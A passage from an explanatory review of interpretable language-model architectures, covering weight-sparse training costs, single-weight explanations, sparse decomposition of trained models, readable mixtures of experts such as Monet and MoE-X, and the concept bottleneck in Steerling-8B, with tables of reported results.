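|---|---|---|
| Weights × activations | The layer's output | Yes |
| Weights × output gradient | The gradient for earlier layers | Yes |
| Activations × output gradient | The gradient for the weights | No |

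Even if sparsity meant the first two took no time, the last would still take as long as before, so a training step could be at most about three times faster. Most of the resulting gradient is useless, because it belongs to weights that will be zero after the update. But those weights are hard to identify in advance, since which ones become zero depends on the gradient. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating which weights will be zero, or choosing them only once every many steps.

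The optimiser is also dense because it stores two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. Keeping the averages only for the most important weights noticeably harmed training.

Annealing also adds computation. If the share of nonzero weights falls linearly to one in a thousand over the first half of training, it averages about 25 per cent over the run. Even a chip that skipped every zero would then do about 250 times as much work as for a model that was sparse from the start. Drori's exponential schedule reduces the average to about 8 per cent for a model that ends with one weight in 500 nonzero. Gao and colleagues also tried making the model sparse within the first few steps and reached a similar final loss, so most of this extra computation may be avoidable.

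They consider these training problems solvable, but they didn't use the faster methods for their own models because that would have meant rebuilding their code in a way that slowed down experiments. The training compute they report is therefore for software that made little use of the zero weights, and it could be lower.

### The trade-off between capability and interpretability

Gao and colleagues plotted each model's pretraining loss against the size of its circuits. The best combinations form a frontier along which lower loss comes only with larger circuits.

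| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Higher | Smaller |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training tokens | Lower | Generally larger |

Widening the model helps because a nonzero weight carries information in its position as well as its value. Each tenfold increase in the total number of weights adds about 3.3 bits to the information in each nonzero weight's position. Each neuron also has fewer nonzero weights, and so fewer connections to trace. Widening therefore improves both measures, but on hardware that multiplies the zeros, ten times as many weights require ten times as much compute.

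At the amounts of data Gao and colleagues used, training on more tokens lowered the loss but also made the circuits larger, so it didn't generally improve the tradeoff between the two. A researcher who wants readable circuits would therefore do better to use additional compute to widen the model.

The results also depend on how one measures interpretability. Gao and colleagues tested whether they could replace every activation in a circuit with a two-valued switch, which would make the circuit simpler to explain. These results were noisy, but wider models generally did better on this test, while models with fewer nonzero weights generally did worse, even though their circuits were smaller. Making the activations sparser improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size up to a point, then worsened it.

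The frontier is known only for small models. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in late 2026. One reason may be that a model with ten times as many nonzero weights, but the same number of connections per neuron, must be ten times as wide and so have a hundred times as many weights in total. An eight-layer model of width 2,048 with 1 per cent of its weights nonzero has about 4 million nonzero weights out of 400 million, not counting the embeddings. With 40 million nonzero weights and the same number of connections per neuron, it would have about 40 billion weights in total.

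This is a serious obstacle for Gao and colleagues, who hope to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. They don't expect to train frontier models this way. One option is to accept milder sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used models with 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Its main circuit comparisons used models with 75 per cent of the weights set to zero, partly to keep the circuits readable.

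Part of the model can also be left dense. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, Drori's sparse model has a sparse core and a dense output head (the final matrix, which turns the hidden state into a score for each token). They say this hybrid recovers more of the frontier than a fully sparse model. They measured its loss as 2.98 nats on the stories it was trained on, but give no loss for a dense or fully sparse model to compare it with, so the loss gap is unknown.

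The head may not even have been dense. Drori doesn't mention a dense head, and the published model sizes suggest there wasn't one. The size of the dense model implies a vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens. At a width of 1,024, a dense head would then need about 4 million weights, but Drori's model of that width has only 0.5 million nonzero weights in total. A hybrid may still be a good idea, but there is no reliable figure for how much it helps.

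### Explaining individual weights

Circuits show how a model does a chosen task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked instead whether a single weight has an understandable role across all the text a model processes. Their method sets one weight to zero and finds the positions where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads the text around those positions and writes short Python functions meant to predict where the weight matters.

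To test a function f, they remove the weight everywhere except where f is true, and calculate

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where f is true − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

A recovery of 1 means that the weight matters only where the function predicts it does. A second test restores the weight only where the function is false, which should recover almost nothing. A function passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the function is true at no more than half of all positions. For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the best function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". Its recoveries were 100 per cent and 0 per cent.

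The table gives the percentage of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The strict test uses ten more text samples and counts a weight only if its average score is reliably high. Pythia-70m is an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
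| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The sparse one did about six times better on the strict test. Part of the difference may arise because a dense model spreads its computation across many more weights, so removing one often has too small an effect to measure reliably. But the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects on the loss, so this can't be the whole explanation.

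Even so, 85 to 90 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the strict test. Some of them probably have a clear role that the functions can't describe. For example, one weight that helps stop the model from closing a string too early scored −0.98 when the function could check only the current token, but 0.83 when it could also check the previous eight. The pass rates vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, although the order of the four models stays the same. A successful function predicts only when a weight matters, not what it does.

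### Making a trained model sparse

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests reducing or avoiding the training cost by developing more efficient training methods or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues took a first step toward extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations, but this still requires training a sparse model.

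Deleting the smaller weights of a finished model takes much less compute, but it doesn't seem to make circuits simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on image models and suggests that training with sparsity lets a network organise its computation around the few available connections, whereas deleting weights afterwards leaves the dense model's organisation in place. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the study didn't train a sparse version of the same model from scratch.

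A more promising method replaces the units as well as the weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each trained weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. If h is the input to the layer, the output changes from hW to

hAB = Σᵢ (h · aᵢ) bᵢ

where aᵢ is a column of A and bᵢ is a row of B. Each term acts as a new unit that reads from the few channels where aᵢ is nonzero and writes to the few where bᵢ is nonzero. The method chooses A and B to keep hAB close to hW on a sample of real activations, within a fixed budget of nonzero entries.

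Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a sparse model trained from scratch. Both models have 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices, about 32 per cent of the original number.

| Method | Tokens used | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition alone | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposition, then finetuning the nonzero values | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
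| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

After finetuning, the decomposed model matched the sparse one with about 140 times fewer tokens. This excludes the tokens used to train GPT-2, so the saving applies only when a dense model already exists. The two models' circuits were about the same size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits affected the decomposed model's performance but hardly changed the sparse model's.

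Both models were far less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, with about one weight in three remaining instead of one in a hundred or a thousand. The experiment therefore shows that decomposition is an efficient way to reach moderate sparsity, but not that it can produce circuits as simple as those in the sparsest models. Yan and colleagues found the same trade-off when they decomposed a single matrix. Setting 75 per cent of its entries to zero instead of 50 per cent gave circuits with fewer edges but a somewhat higher loss. They also applied the method to one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-27B, and again found smaller circuits than with other ways of analysing a finished model. Replacing every matrix in a model of that size would be a much harder test, because the errors accumulate from layer to layer. In GPT-2 Small, these errors meant that finetuning had to recover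 0.46 nats.

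## Mixtures of experts: sparsity that can save compute

Weight-sparse models waste compute because chips can't easily skip scattered zeros. Mixtures of experts skip large blocks of weights instead, so they can reach a lower loss than dense models that do the same amount of arithmetic. Most large language models now use them for this reason. Researchers have also built mixtures that are meant to be readable. Some of these match or beat dense models, but ordinary mixtures often beat dense models too, so this doesn't show that readability doesn't hurt performance. Compared with ordinary mixtures, the readable ones range from about equal to noticeably worse, and the evidence that people can understand them is uneven.

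### How routing works

In a mixture of experts, several parallel networks, the experts, take the place of a layer's single MLP. A small router decides which of them process each token:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. It keeps the few highest scores and drops the rest.
3. A softmax turns the remaining scores into weights gᵢ that sum to one.
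4. The selected experts process x, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of their results, y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x).

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router keeps the top two. A softmax over those two scores gives the experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the model does not run the other two experts for this token.

This kind of sparsity suits existing chips because each expert is a dense block of weights. The software groups all the tokens in a batch routed to the same expert and multiplies them by that expert's weights in one dense operation. The main drawback is that the hardware must hold every expert in memory, even though each token uses only a few.

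Routing also makes training less stable. Only the selected experts receive a gradient, so an expert that starts slightly ahead gets more tokens, improves faster and then receives even more tokens. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to N Σ fₑPₑ, where N is the number of experts, fₑ is the share of tokens that expert e receives and Pₑ is the average probability the router assigns to it. With four experts, this quantity is 1 when they are used equally and 4 when the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1.

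### Equal active parameters or equal total parameters

*Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (Wael, 2026) shows how much a comparison between sparse and dense models depends on whether they are matched by active or total parameters. Wael trained a mixture with four experts per layer, two of them active, on 426 million tokens of TinyStories, then trained one dense model with the same number of active parameters and another with the same total. Without the balancing penalty, an early version of the mixture that used one expert per token collapsed within 100 steps, with most layers sending nearly every token to a single expert. The table gives the average loss over three runs of each final model.

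| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal active | 14.9M | 14.9M | 1.655 |
| Mixture | 21.1M | 14.8M | 1.579 |
| Dense, equal total | 21.1M | 21.1M | 1.561 |

The mixture's loss was 0.076 nats lower than that of the dense model of equal active size and 0.018 nats higher than that of the dense model of equal total size. Both differences are large compared with the variation between runs, about 0.002 nats. The mixture got about four fifths of the benefit of the larger dense model while using no more parameters per token than the smaller one.

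As training went on, the mixture moved further ahead of the smaller dense model and closer to the larger one, but never overtook it. It might at a larger scale. Wael cites 2026 work by Li and colleagues in which bigger, carefully tuned mixtures beat dense models even at equal total parameters and compute.

The comparison at equal active parameters slightly favours the mixture. In models this small, the token embedding table makes up much of the parameter count, and the mixture's table is smaller because its residual stream is narrower. Outside the table, the mixture uses about 7.1 million parameters per token, compared with 5.3 million for the dense model. The runs took similar times, between 8.8 and 9.6 hours each on one consumer graphics card, and Wael doesn't claim that the mixture trains faster.

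The natural way to compare a mixture of experts with a dense model is at equal active parameters when compute is the limit, and at equal total parameters when memory is the limit. An interpretable mixture that matches a dense model's performance at equal active parameters may still need several times the memory.

### How readable ordinary mixtures are

In theory, mixtures of experts should be easier to understand because, as Elhage and colleagues noted, a network that skips its inactive neurons has less to gain from superposition.

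Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, compared a dense network with mixtures of experts in a toy setting where each model compresses 100 features and then recovers them. The dense network had 20 dimensions, and the mixtures split 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented more features per dimension, which means more superposition, while the mixtures stayed closer to one. Features in different experts also can't interfere with each other.

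However, the dense network had lower reconstruction loss than Chaudhari and colleagues' mixtures with the same total parameters at every level of feature sparsity. The gap was roughly 0.03 to 0.08, and it was smaller with more experts. This result does not support their suggestion that mixtures may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance".

Superposition also fell as the number of experts rose, though part of that trend may come from how superposition was measured. The formula divides by the number of active experts, which was 1, 2 and 5 in the three mixtures, even though its routing weights already sum to one. This doesn't affect the comparison between the dense network and the four-expert mixture, because that mixture has one active expert.

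In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) probed 12 real language models for 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages and elements of LaTeX, a typesetting system. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and trained a simple classifier to recognise it from 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model may have a neuron dedicated to the concept. If accuracy keeps rising as the classifier gets more neurons, the concept is spread across several neurons.

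In the mixtures, one neuron was often nearly as good as 64, while the dense models usually needed several. The mixture OLMoE, which has about 1 billion active parameters out of 7 billion, beat a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so total size doesn't explain the result. Mixtures that activate a smaller share of their experts also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8.

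But the method favours mixtures in two ways. First, the classifier for an expert sees only the tokens the router sent there, so the router has already done some of the sorting. Second, Herbst and colleagues report the best expert in the best layer for each concept. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to choose from, while a dense model has one MLP per layer, so the mixture has many more chances to contain a good neuron by luck. The trend with sparser routing has the same problem, because those models tend to have more experts. A useful control would give the dense models' classifiers the same filtered tokens and the same number of neuron groups to choose from.

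Herbst and colleagues conclude that the whole expert is a good unit to interpret. They used a language model to label hundreds of experts, which they describe as narrow specialists in tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, give a more complicated picture of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the output of each of three layers. The layer's output is a weighted sum over experts, so they could split each feature's activation exactly into a constant and one contribution per expert:

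fᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ)

Here uⱼ is the output of expert j, gⱼ is its routing weight, and wᵢ is the direction the autoencoder reads for feature i. They defined an expert as dominating a feature if it accounts for at least 20 per cent of the positive contributions to the feature, averaged over a large body of text.

In layer 30, 62 per cent of the features were each dominated by exactly one expert, and 85 per cent by one or two. Unequal routing weights alone don't explain this, because the largest contribution to a feature averaged 51 per cent of the total, whereas the largest routing weight averaged 23 per cent.

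Each expert dominated about 9,200 features on average. That average is hard to interpret alone, because a million features divided among 128 experts come to about 8,200 each, and an autoencoder can split one concept into several features. The descriptions of the features are more informative. For expert 50, 87 per cent of them concerned Java development, compared with 2 per cent for the other experts. Another expert was less specialised, with 59 per cent of its descriptions concerning arithmetic and polynomials. Expert 72 covered two unrelated subjects, algorithms and physical fitness.

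Both studies find that experts specialise in something narrower than broad domains such as code. They differ on how reliable an expert is as a unit of analysis. A label such as "Java" summarises thousands of features without identifying which of them was active, and a single-subject label for expert 72 would misdescribe about half of what it does. Zhuo and colleagues also needed a large autoencoder to get their results, and they studied no dense model, so their work doesn't show that mixtures are easier to interpret than dense models. *Sparsity and Superposition* doesn't settle the question either, since it uses "monosemantic" to mean less overlap between features, not neurons with a single meaning. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) argues that single meanings belong to the paths through the experts, not to the experts themselves.

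### Tiny linear experts

The experts in ordinary mixtures are large, so knowing which one was active leaves most of the computation unexplained. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its activation function. The layer computes

output = Σ gᵢ (aᵢ · z) bᵢ

where z is the layer's input, aᵢ is the vector that neuron i reads, bᵢ is the vector it writes, and gᵢ is its score from the router. The sum includes only the selected neurons. If a neuron has a score of 0.5 and aᵢ · z is 4, it adds 2bᵢ to the output. Once the scores are fixed, the whole layer is a single matrix multiplication. It can still compute nonlinear functions, because both the choice of neurons and their scores depend on z.

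Scoring every neuron separately would use up the compute that sparsity saves, so the router arranges the neurons in grids. In the 4-billion-parameter model, each layer has 16 grids of 100 by 100 neurons. The router scores each grid's 100 rows and 100 columns, and a neuron's score is the sum of its row and column scores. The router selects the eight highest-scoring neurons in each grid, so each token uses 128 of the layer's 160,000 neurons, or 0.08 per cent.

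Schug trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on web text at four compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. These are small experiments, since the largest budget is about enough to train a dense 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. At each budget, Schug compared the layer types using the best model size for each. The tiny experts had lower perplexity than both kinds of dense MLP tested.

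The comparison with other mixtures is less clear. Schug's summary says that the new layer improves perplexity, but the discussion of results calls it "competitive". The paper shows the differences in loss only as graphs, without exact figures. Schug compared the layer with a fairly coarse mixture, with 2 of 16 experts active, and with PEER, an earlier design by Xu Owen He that also uses single-neuron experts but includes an activation function. Schug tuned the training settings on a dense model, so they should not favour the new layer.

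The paper does give figures for changes to the layer itself, measured in models with 1.2 billion parameters:

| Version | Perplexity | Loss gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear neurons | 18.19 | 0 |
| With PEER's router | 18.30 | 0.006 |
| With Swish | 20.64 | 0.13 |
| With GeLU | 20.84 | 0.14 |
| With ReLU | 21.09 | 0.15 |

Adding any of the three common activation functions made the model clearly worse, probably because all three suppress negative values. The router already limits the layer to 128 neurons, and an activation function that suppresses many of those leaves few that contribute to the output. A linear neuron can also push the output in either direction along bᵢ. In this case, omitting the activation function makes the layer easier to analyse and also lowers the loss.

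The savings are only in arithmetic. The tiny experts in the 4-billion-parameter model have 287 million weights per layer, about 70 times as many as the roughly 4 million in a dense MLP in a model of the same width and depth. They also lack the dense blocks that make ordinary mixtures fast, because each token needs its own set of vectors scattered across memory. Schug warns that equal arithmetic doesn't mean equal training time on current chips, and reports no speed advantage.

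The evidence for interpretability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on TinyStories. Schug treated the list of selected neurons and their scores as a fingerprint of the computation at each token, and compared fingerprints across stories. The fingerprints for names clustered together, close to those for pronouns. For "dog" in a new story, the most similar fingerprints included those for "cat", "kitten" and "bunny", but for "wore", even the closest matches were distant and unrelated.

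To test whether these selections matter, Schug gave the model prompts such as "The turtle was" and replaced the neuron scores with those from a prompt with a different noun. This shifted the prediction part of the way toward the other noun's usual adjective. Swapping the scores at the noun had more effect than swapping them at the word just before the answer. The effects were moderate, and Schug suggests that other parts of the model also store these facts.

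This shows that similar inputs use similar sets of neurons, but it doesn't show what any one neuron does. Schug didn't run the same nearest-neighbour search on a dense model's activations for comparison. Some of the structure comes from the router, because neurons in the same row or column share part of their score and tend to be active together.

### Monet: a quarter of a million experts per layer

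*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) also uses very many experts but reduces the memory they need. Each layer has 262,144 experts (512 × 512), each made by combining one part from a set of 512 with one part from a second set of 512. In the horizontal version, the first part reads the input and the second writes the output. In the vertical version, each part supplies half of the expert's neurons. By comparison, Park and colleagues calculate that a million separate PEER experts would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model of width 2,048.

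Sharing parts removes the saving in compute. Tokens need so many different combinations that Monet computes all the parts for every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero. Its active parameter count is therefore nearly the same as its total, so a dense model of similar size is a fair baseline. Park and colleagues trained both the Monet and dense models on 100 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests for the vertical version of Monet, which did better than the horizontal one.

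| Size of dense model / Monet | Dense, no examples | Monet, no examples | Dense, five examples | Monet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770M / 850M | 46.3% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 48.4% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 3.8B / 4.1B | 52.0% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Monet scores 0.6 to 1.7 points below the dense models in every column, although it has 8 to 10 per cent more parameters. The horizontal version trails them by 1.7 to 3.2 points. Guessing would score about 32 per cent on average, so the 1.7-point drop at the largest size is about 7 per cent of the dense model's margin over chance. On CommonsenseQA with five examples, the largest vertical model scored 52.5 per cent, against 57.4 for the dense model. Park and colleagues describe Monet as competitive, which is reasonable, but it is less accurate than the dense models.

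The Monet paper also tests Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders inserted, so that later layers receive the reconstructed activations. The model's average benchmark score fell from 57.1 to 47.3 per cent or lower, a far larger loss than Monet's. But researchers usually run an autoencoder alongside a model, without passing its reconstructions to later layers.

The evidence that single experts have single meanings is partly anecdotal. Park and colleagues present expert 147,040 in one model as an expert on chemical compounds. The examples that activate it most strongly include HClO and SO₂, but also products called "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", so it may respond to combinations of letters and numbers more than to chemistry. They also report removing knowledge of a domain or language by switching off experts, without harming general performance.

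### MoE-X: choosing the experts with the fewest active neurons

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) introduce MoE-X, a design with a small number of large experts, and try to make the neurons inside those experts readable. They point out that a mixture is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which most neurons are off, but in an ordinary mixture nearly all the neurons inside a selected expert are active. MoE-X makes two changes.

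The first is to use ReLU inside the experts, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 in a chess model. The second is a router that favours experts likely to have few active neurons. To avoid running every expert, it treats the inputs to an expert's neurons as normally distributed and estimates their mean and standard deviation from the expert's weights. Half the neurons should be active if the mean is zero, but only 16 per cent if it is one standard deviation below zero.

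Yang and colleagues compared designs on records of chess games, where neurons can be checked against the actual position on the board. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron for each property of the position detects that property, averaged over all properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position. All models had the same number of active parameters.

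| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Softmax linear units | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are too close to rank the designs. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, which may have helped it. The interpretability scores differ much more. The ordinary mixture achieves nearly all of the improvement in coverage and about half of that in reconstruction. Most of the rest comes from ReLU, which alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, while the special router added only another 0.011.

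Some of the ordinary mixture's lead may come from having more neurons in total. Its eight experts have 2,048 neurons each, for a total of 16,384, four times as many as the dense model. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues found that wider dense models also had higher coverage.

Monet scored below the dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't specialise independently because they share parts, and call for a re-evaluation of claims in this area. But Yang and colleagues tested neurons, whereas Park and colleagues say that it is Monet's experts that each have a single meaning, so the test may have missed what Monet does well.

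In language models, MoE-X neurons were about as easy to describe automatically as the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and neurons in a larger MoE-X were easier to describe.

### Mixture of Decoders: replacing layers of a trained model

Replacing the layers of an existing model can avoid the need to train a new one. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) train a layer called a Mixture of Decoders to imitate the MLP of a finished model. The usual tool for this is a transcoder, a wide MLP in which only K neurons are active at a time. A transcoder's output combines only K fixed vectors, so it approximates the original MLP poorly when K is small.

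A Mixture of Decoders first computes an ordinary dense MLP output. Each active expert then uses a vector to rescale this output channel by channel. If the dense output is (3, −1) and the only active expert has the vector (2, 0.5) and a weight of 1, the layer outputs (6, −0.5). Because each expert needs only this vector and another for the router, a layer can have tens of thousands of experts. Every expert still acts as a full matrix on the hidden neurons.

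Oldfield and colleagues tested the design by replacing one MLP at a time in four models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every K, the design kept the model's loss closer to the original than transcoders of the same size did, and its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. Individual experts were about as good as transcoder neurons at detecting news topics and other known concepts.

The good reconstruction is less surprising than it sounds, because if one expert were always active at a constant strength, the layer could copy the original MLP exactly and the other experts would have nothing to do. Oldfield and colleagues found that one shared expert tends to emerge and apply a common transformation to all tokens. They could train layers without it with a small loss of accuracy, and strengthening individual experts changed the text the model generated, so the other experts do have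 some effect. But the hidden neurons stay dense, so a label for an expert describes when the layer changes its behaviour, and most of the computation remains as hard to interpret as before.

The replacement layer is also larger, with 37.7 million parameters in GPT-2, eight times as many as the original MLP. The router scores all 21,490 experts for every token, which raises the computation to about 4.5 times the original. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation and suggest a more efficient search for the best experts.

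### The cost compared with an ordinary mixture

Wael's results show how comparison with a dense baseline can hide the performance lost by making a mixture readable. The ordinary mixture was 0.076 nats better than the dense model with equal active parameters, so a readable mixture could lose all of that gain to its constraints and still match the dense model. Mixtures save compute because each token uses only part of the stored capacity, whether or not anyone can read the experts. A fair test therefore compares the readable mixture with an ordinary one that has the same active and total parameters, which is also the model most developers would otherwise train.

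Yang and colleagues make this comparison for language, training models of two sizes on the same web text. The mixtures use 180 million active parameters at the small size and 555 million at the medium size. The dense models have only 124 and 354 million, so the dense results aren't matched in active parameters. The table gives perplexities.

| Test | Dense | Ordinary mixture | MoE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
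| OpenWebText, small | 22.83 | 18.36 | 19.42 |
| LAMBADA, small | 32.71 | 27.63 | 28.11 |
| WikiText-103, small | 49.89 | 45.22 | 43.80 |
| WikiText-2, small | 44.36 | 38.90 | 42.58 |
| OpenWebText, medium | 17.19 | 15.43 | 14.78 |
| LAMBADA, medium | 24.31 | 20.82 | 21.34 |
| WikiText-103, medium | 37.87 | 35.41 | 35.01 |
| WikiText-2, medium | 35.70 | 34.71 | 35.16 |

MoE-X beats the dense model on every test, by 0.16 nats on OpenWebText at the small size. Its loss averages 0.03 nats higher than the ordinary mixture's at the small size and is about the same at the medium size. These averages are uncertain because, at both sizes, MoE-X does better than the ordinary mixture on one WikiText collection and worse on the other, even though the two collections normally share their test articles. The constraints in MoE-X probably hurt performance only slightly, but these results can't distinguish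 a small effect from none.

The closest comparison for Monet is OLMoE, an existing model that Park and colleagues include. After the same number of training tokens, OLMoE averaged 50.2 per cent without examples, using about 1 billion active parameters. Monet averaged 47.8 per cent with 1.4 billion parameters and 51.1 per cent with 4.1 billion. The training recipes differed, and OLMoE has to store 6.9 billion parameters. Even so, Monet seems to need around four times as much compute per token as an ordinary mixture of experts for similar accuracy, a much larger penalty than in the comparison with dense models.

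## Steerling-8B: a concept bottleneck before the output layer

To build a concept bottleneck, designers choose a list of named concepts and then train the model to use them, whereas researchers usually work out what the experts in a readable mixture mean after training. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, has a concept bottleneck. According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), it is the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

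Its designers, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), claim in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the bottleneck imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. At 8 billion parameters, it adds only about 4 per cent more arithmetic. But nobody knows how much it raises the loss at that size, because the paper reports no dense model for comparison. The bottleneck also restricts very little of the network, which is probably the main reason the penalty is small.

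### Concept bottlenecks and diffusion models

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. The network first predicts a set of named concepts and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For example, a bird classifier might estimate the wing colour and beak shape, then use them to choose a species. If the last step is a weighted sum, a user can see how much each concept contributed to the answer, or correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes.

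The list of concepts has to cover everything the answer depends on. In 2025, Sun and colleagues built concept bottleneck language models for tasks such as sorting news stories, using concepts like world, sport, business and technology news. A short list may be enough to sort a story, but not to predict the next word of an arbitrary text. Steerling-8B therefore has a library of 33,732 known concepts, plus two other channels for what the library misses.

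Steerling-8B is also a diffusion language model. During training, a random share of the tokens is replaced with a mask, and the model learns to fill them in. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the mask gives the model a trained representation of a missing word, which helps them measure how much each word of a prompt mattered. A diffusion model's loss averages over different amounts of masking, so it isn't directly comparable with the loss of an autoregressive model, which predicts text from left to right.

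### How the module splits each prediction

The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. In an ordinary model, the output layer takes the final hidden state h and computes a score for every token y, called a logit, by multiplying h by a vector W_y. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The module first rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

1. **Known concepts.** A small network gives each of the 33,732 concepts a strength between 0 and 1. The module keeps the 32 strongest, multiplies each one's learned vector by its strength, and adds the results to get k̂.
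2. **Unknown concepts.** The module does the same with 101,196 concepts that the model develops by itself during training. It keeps the 128 strongest, and their sum is û.
3. **Residual.** Whatever is left over is ε = h − k̂ − û.

The output layer is linear, so every logit splits exactly into three parts:

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose h is (3, 1), the known concepts add up to (2, 0) and the unknown ones to (0.5, 0.5). The residual is then (0.5, 0.5). For a token with W_y = (1, 2), the known concepts contribute 2, the unknown concepts 1.5 and the residual 1.5, for a full logit of 5. The known concepts' 2 can be split further into a contribution from each concept.

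The three parts add up exactly to h because the residual contains whatever the other two miss, so the output layer of the finished model receives the same vector it would receive without the module. The sum would be exact even with random concept vectors, so the training has to make the concepts meaningful and keep the residual small.

It does this with three extra terms in the loss. The first rewards the model for detecting the right known concepts. The labels apply to whole passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens, so the software combines each concept's strengths at the passage's masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once. For strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. The second term trains the unknown concepts to reproduce the part of h that the labelled concepts don't explain. The third penalises overlap between the known and unknown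 parts. Training also randomly drops some of the residual to keep the model from depending on it too much.

For much of training, the software sometimes replaces the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones. This makes the model less likely to encode other information in the concept strengths. In runs with 1.5 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues compared continuing this replacement half the time with phasing it out early. They had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well the tokens each concept promotes match the concept's name. The rating rose to about 3.7 with continued replacement and stalled near 2.6 when it was phased out early. The loss and benchmark scores were about the same, so at least this part of the gain in interpretability seems not to have reduced performance.

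### The scaling study

Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of these four families, they used four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. They estimated the best loss at each budget and fitted a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to a negative exponent. They estimated the irreducible loss in a separate fit.

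The table gives the results with 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| Family | Loss exponent | Irreducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.490 to 1.587) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.137 to 2.471) |

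They list compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, but describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude. No family covers more than a factor of 31. The dense and constrained models share only three budgets, at 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and roughly 10²⁰ operations.

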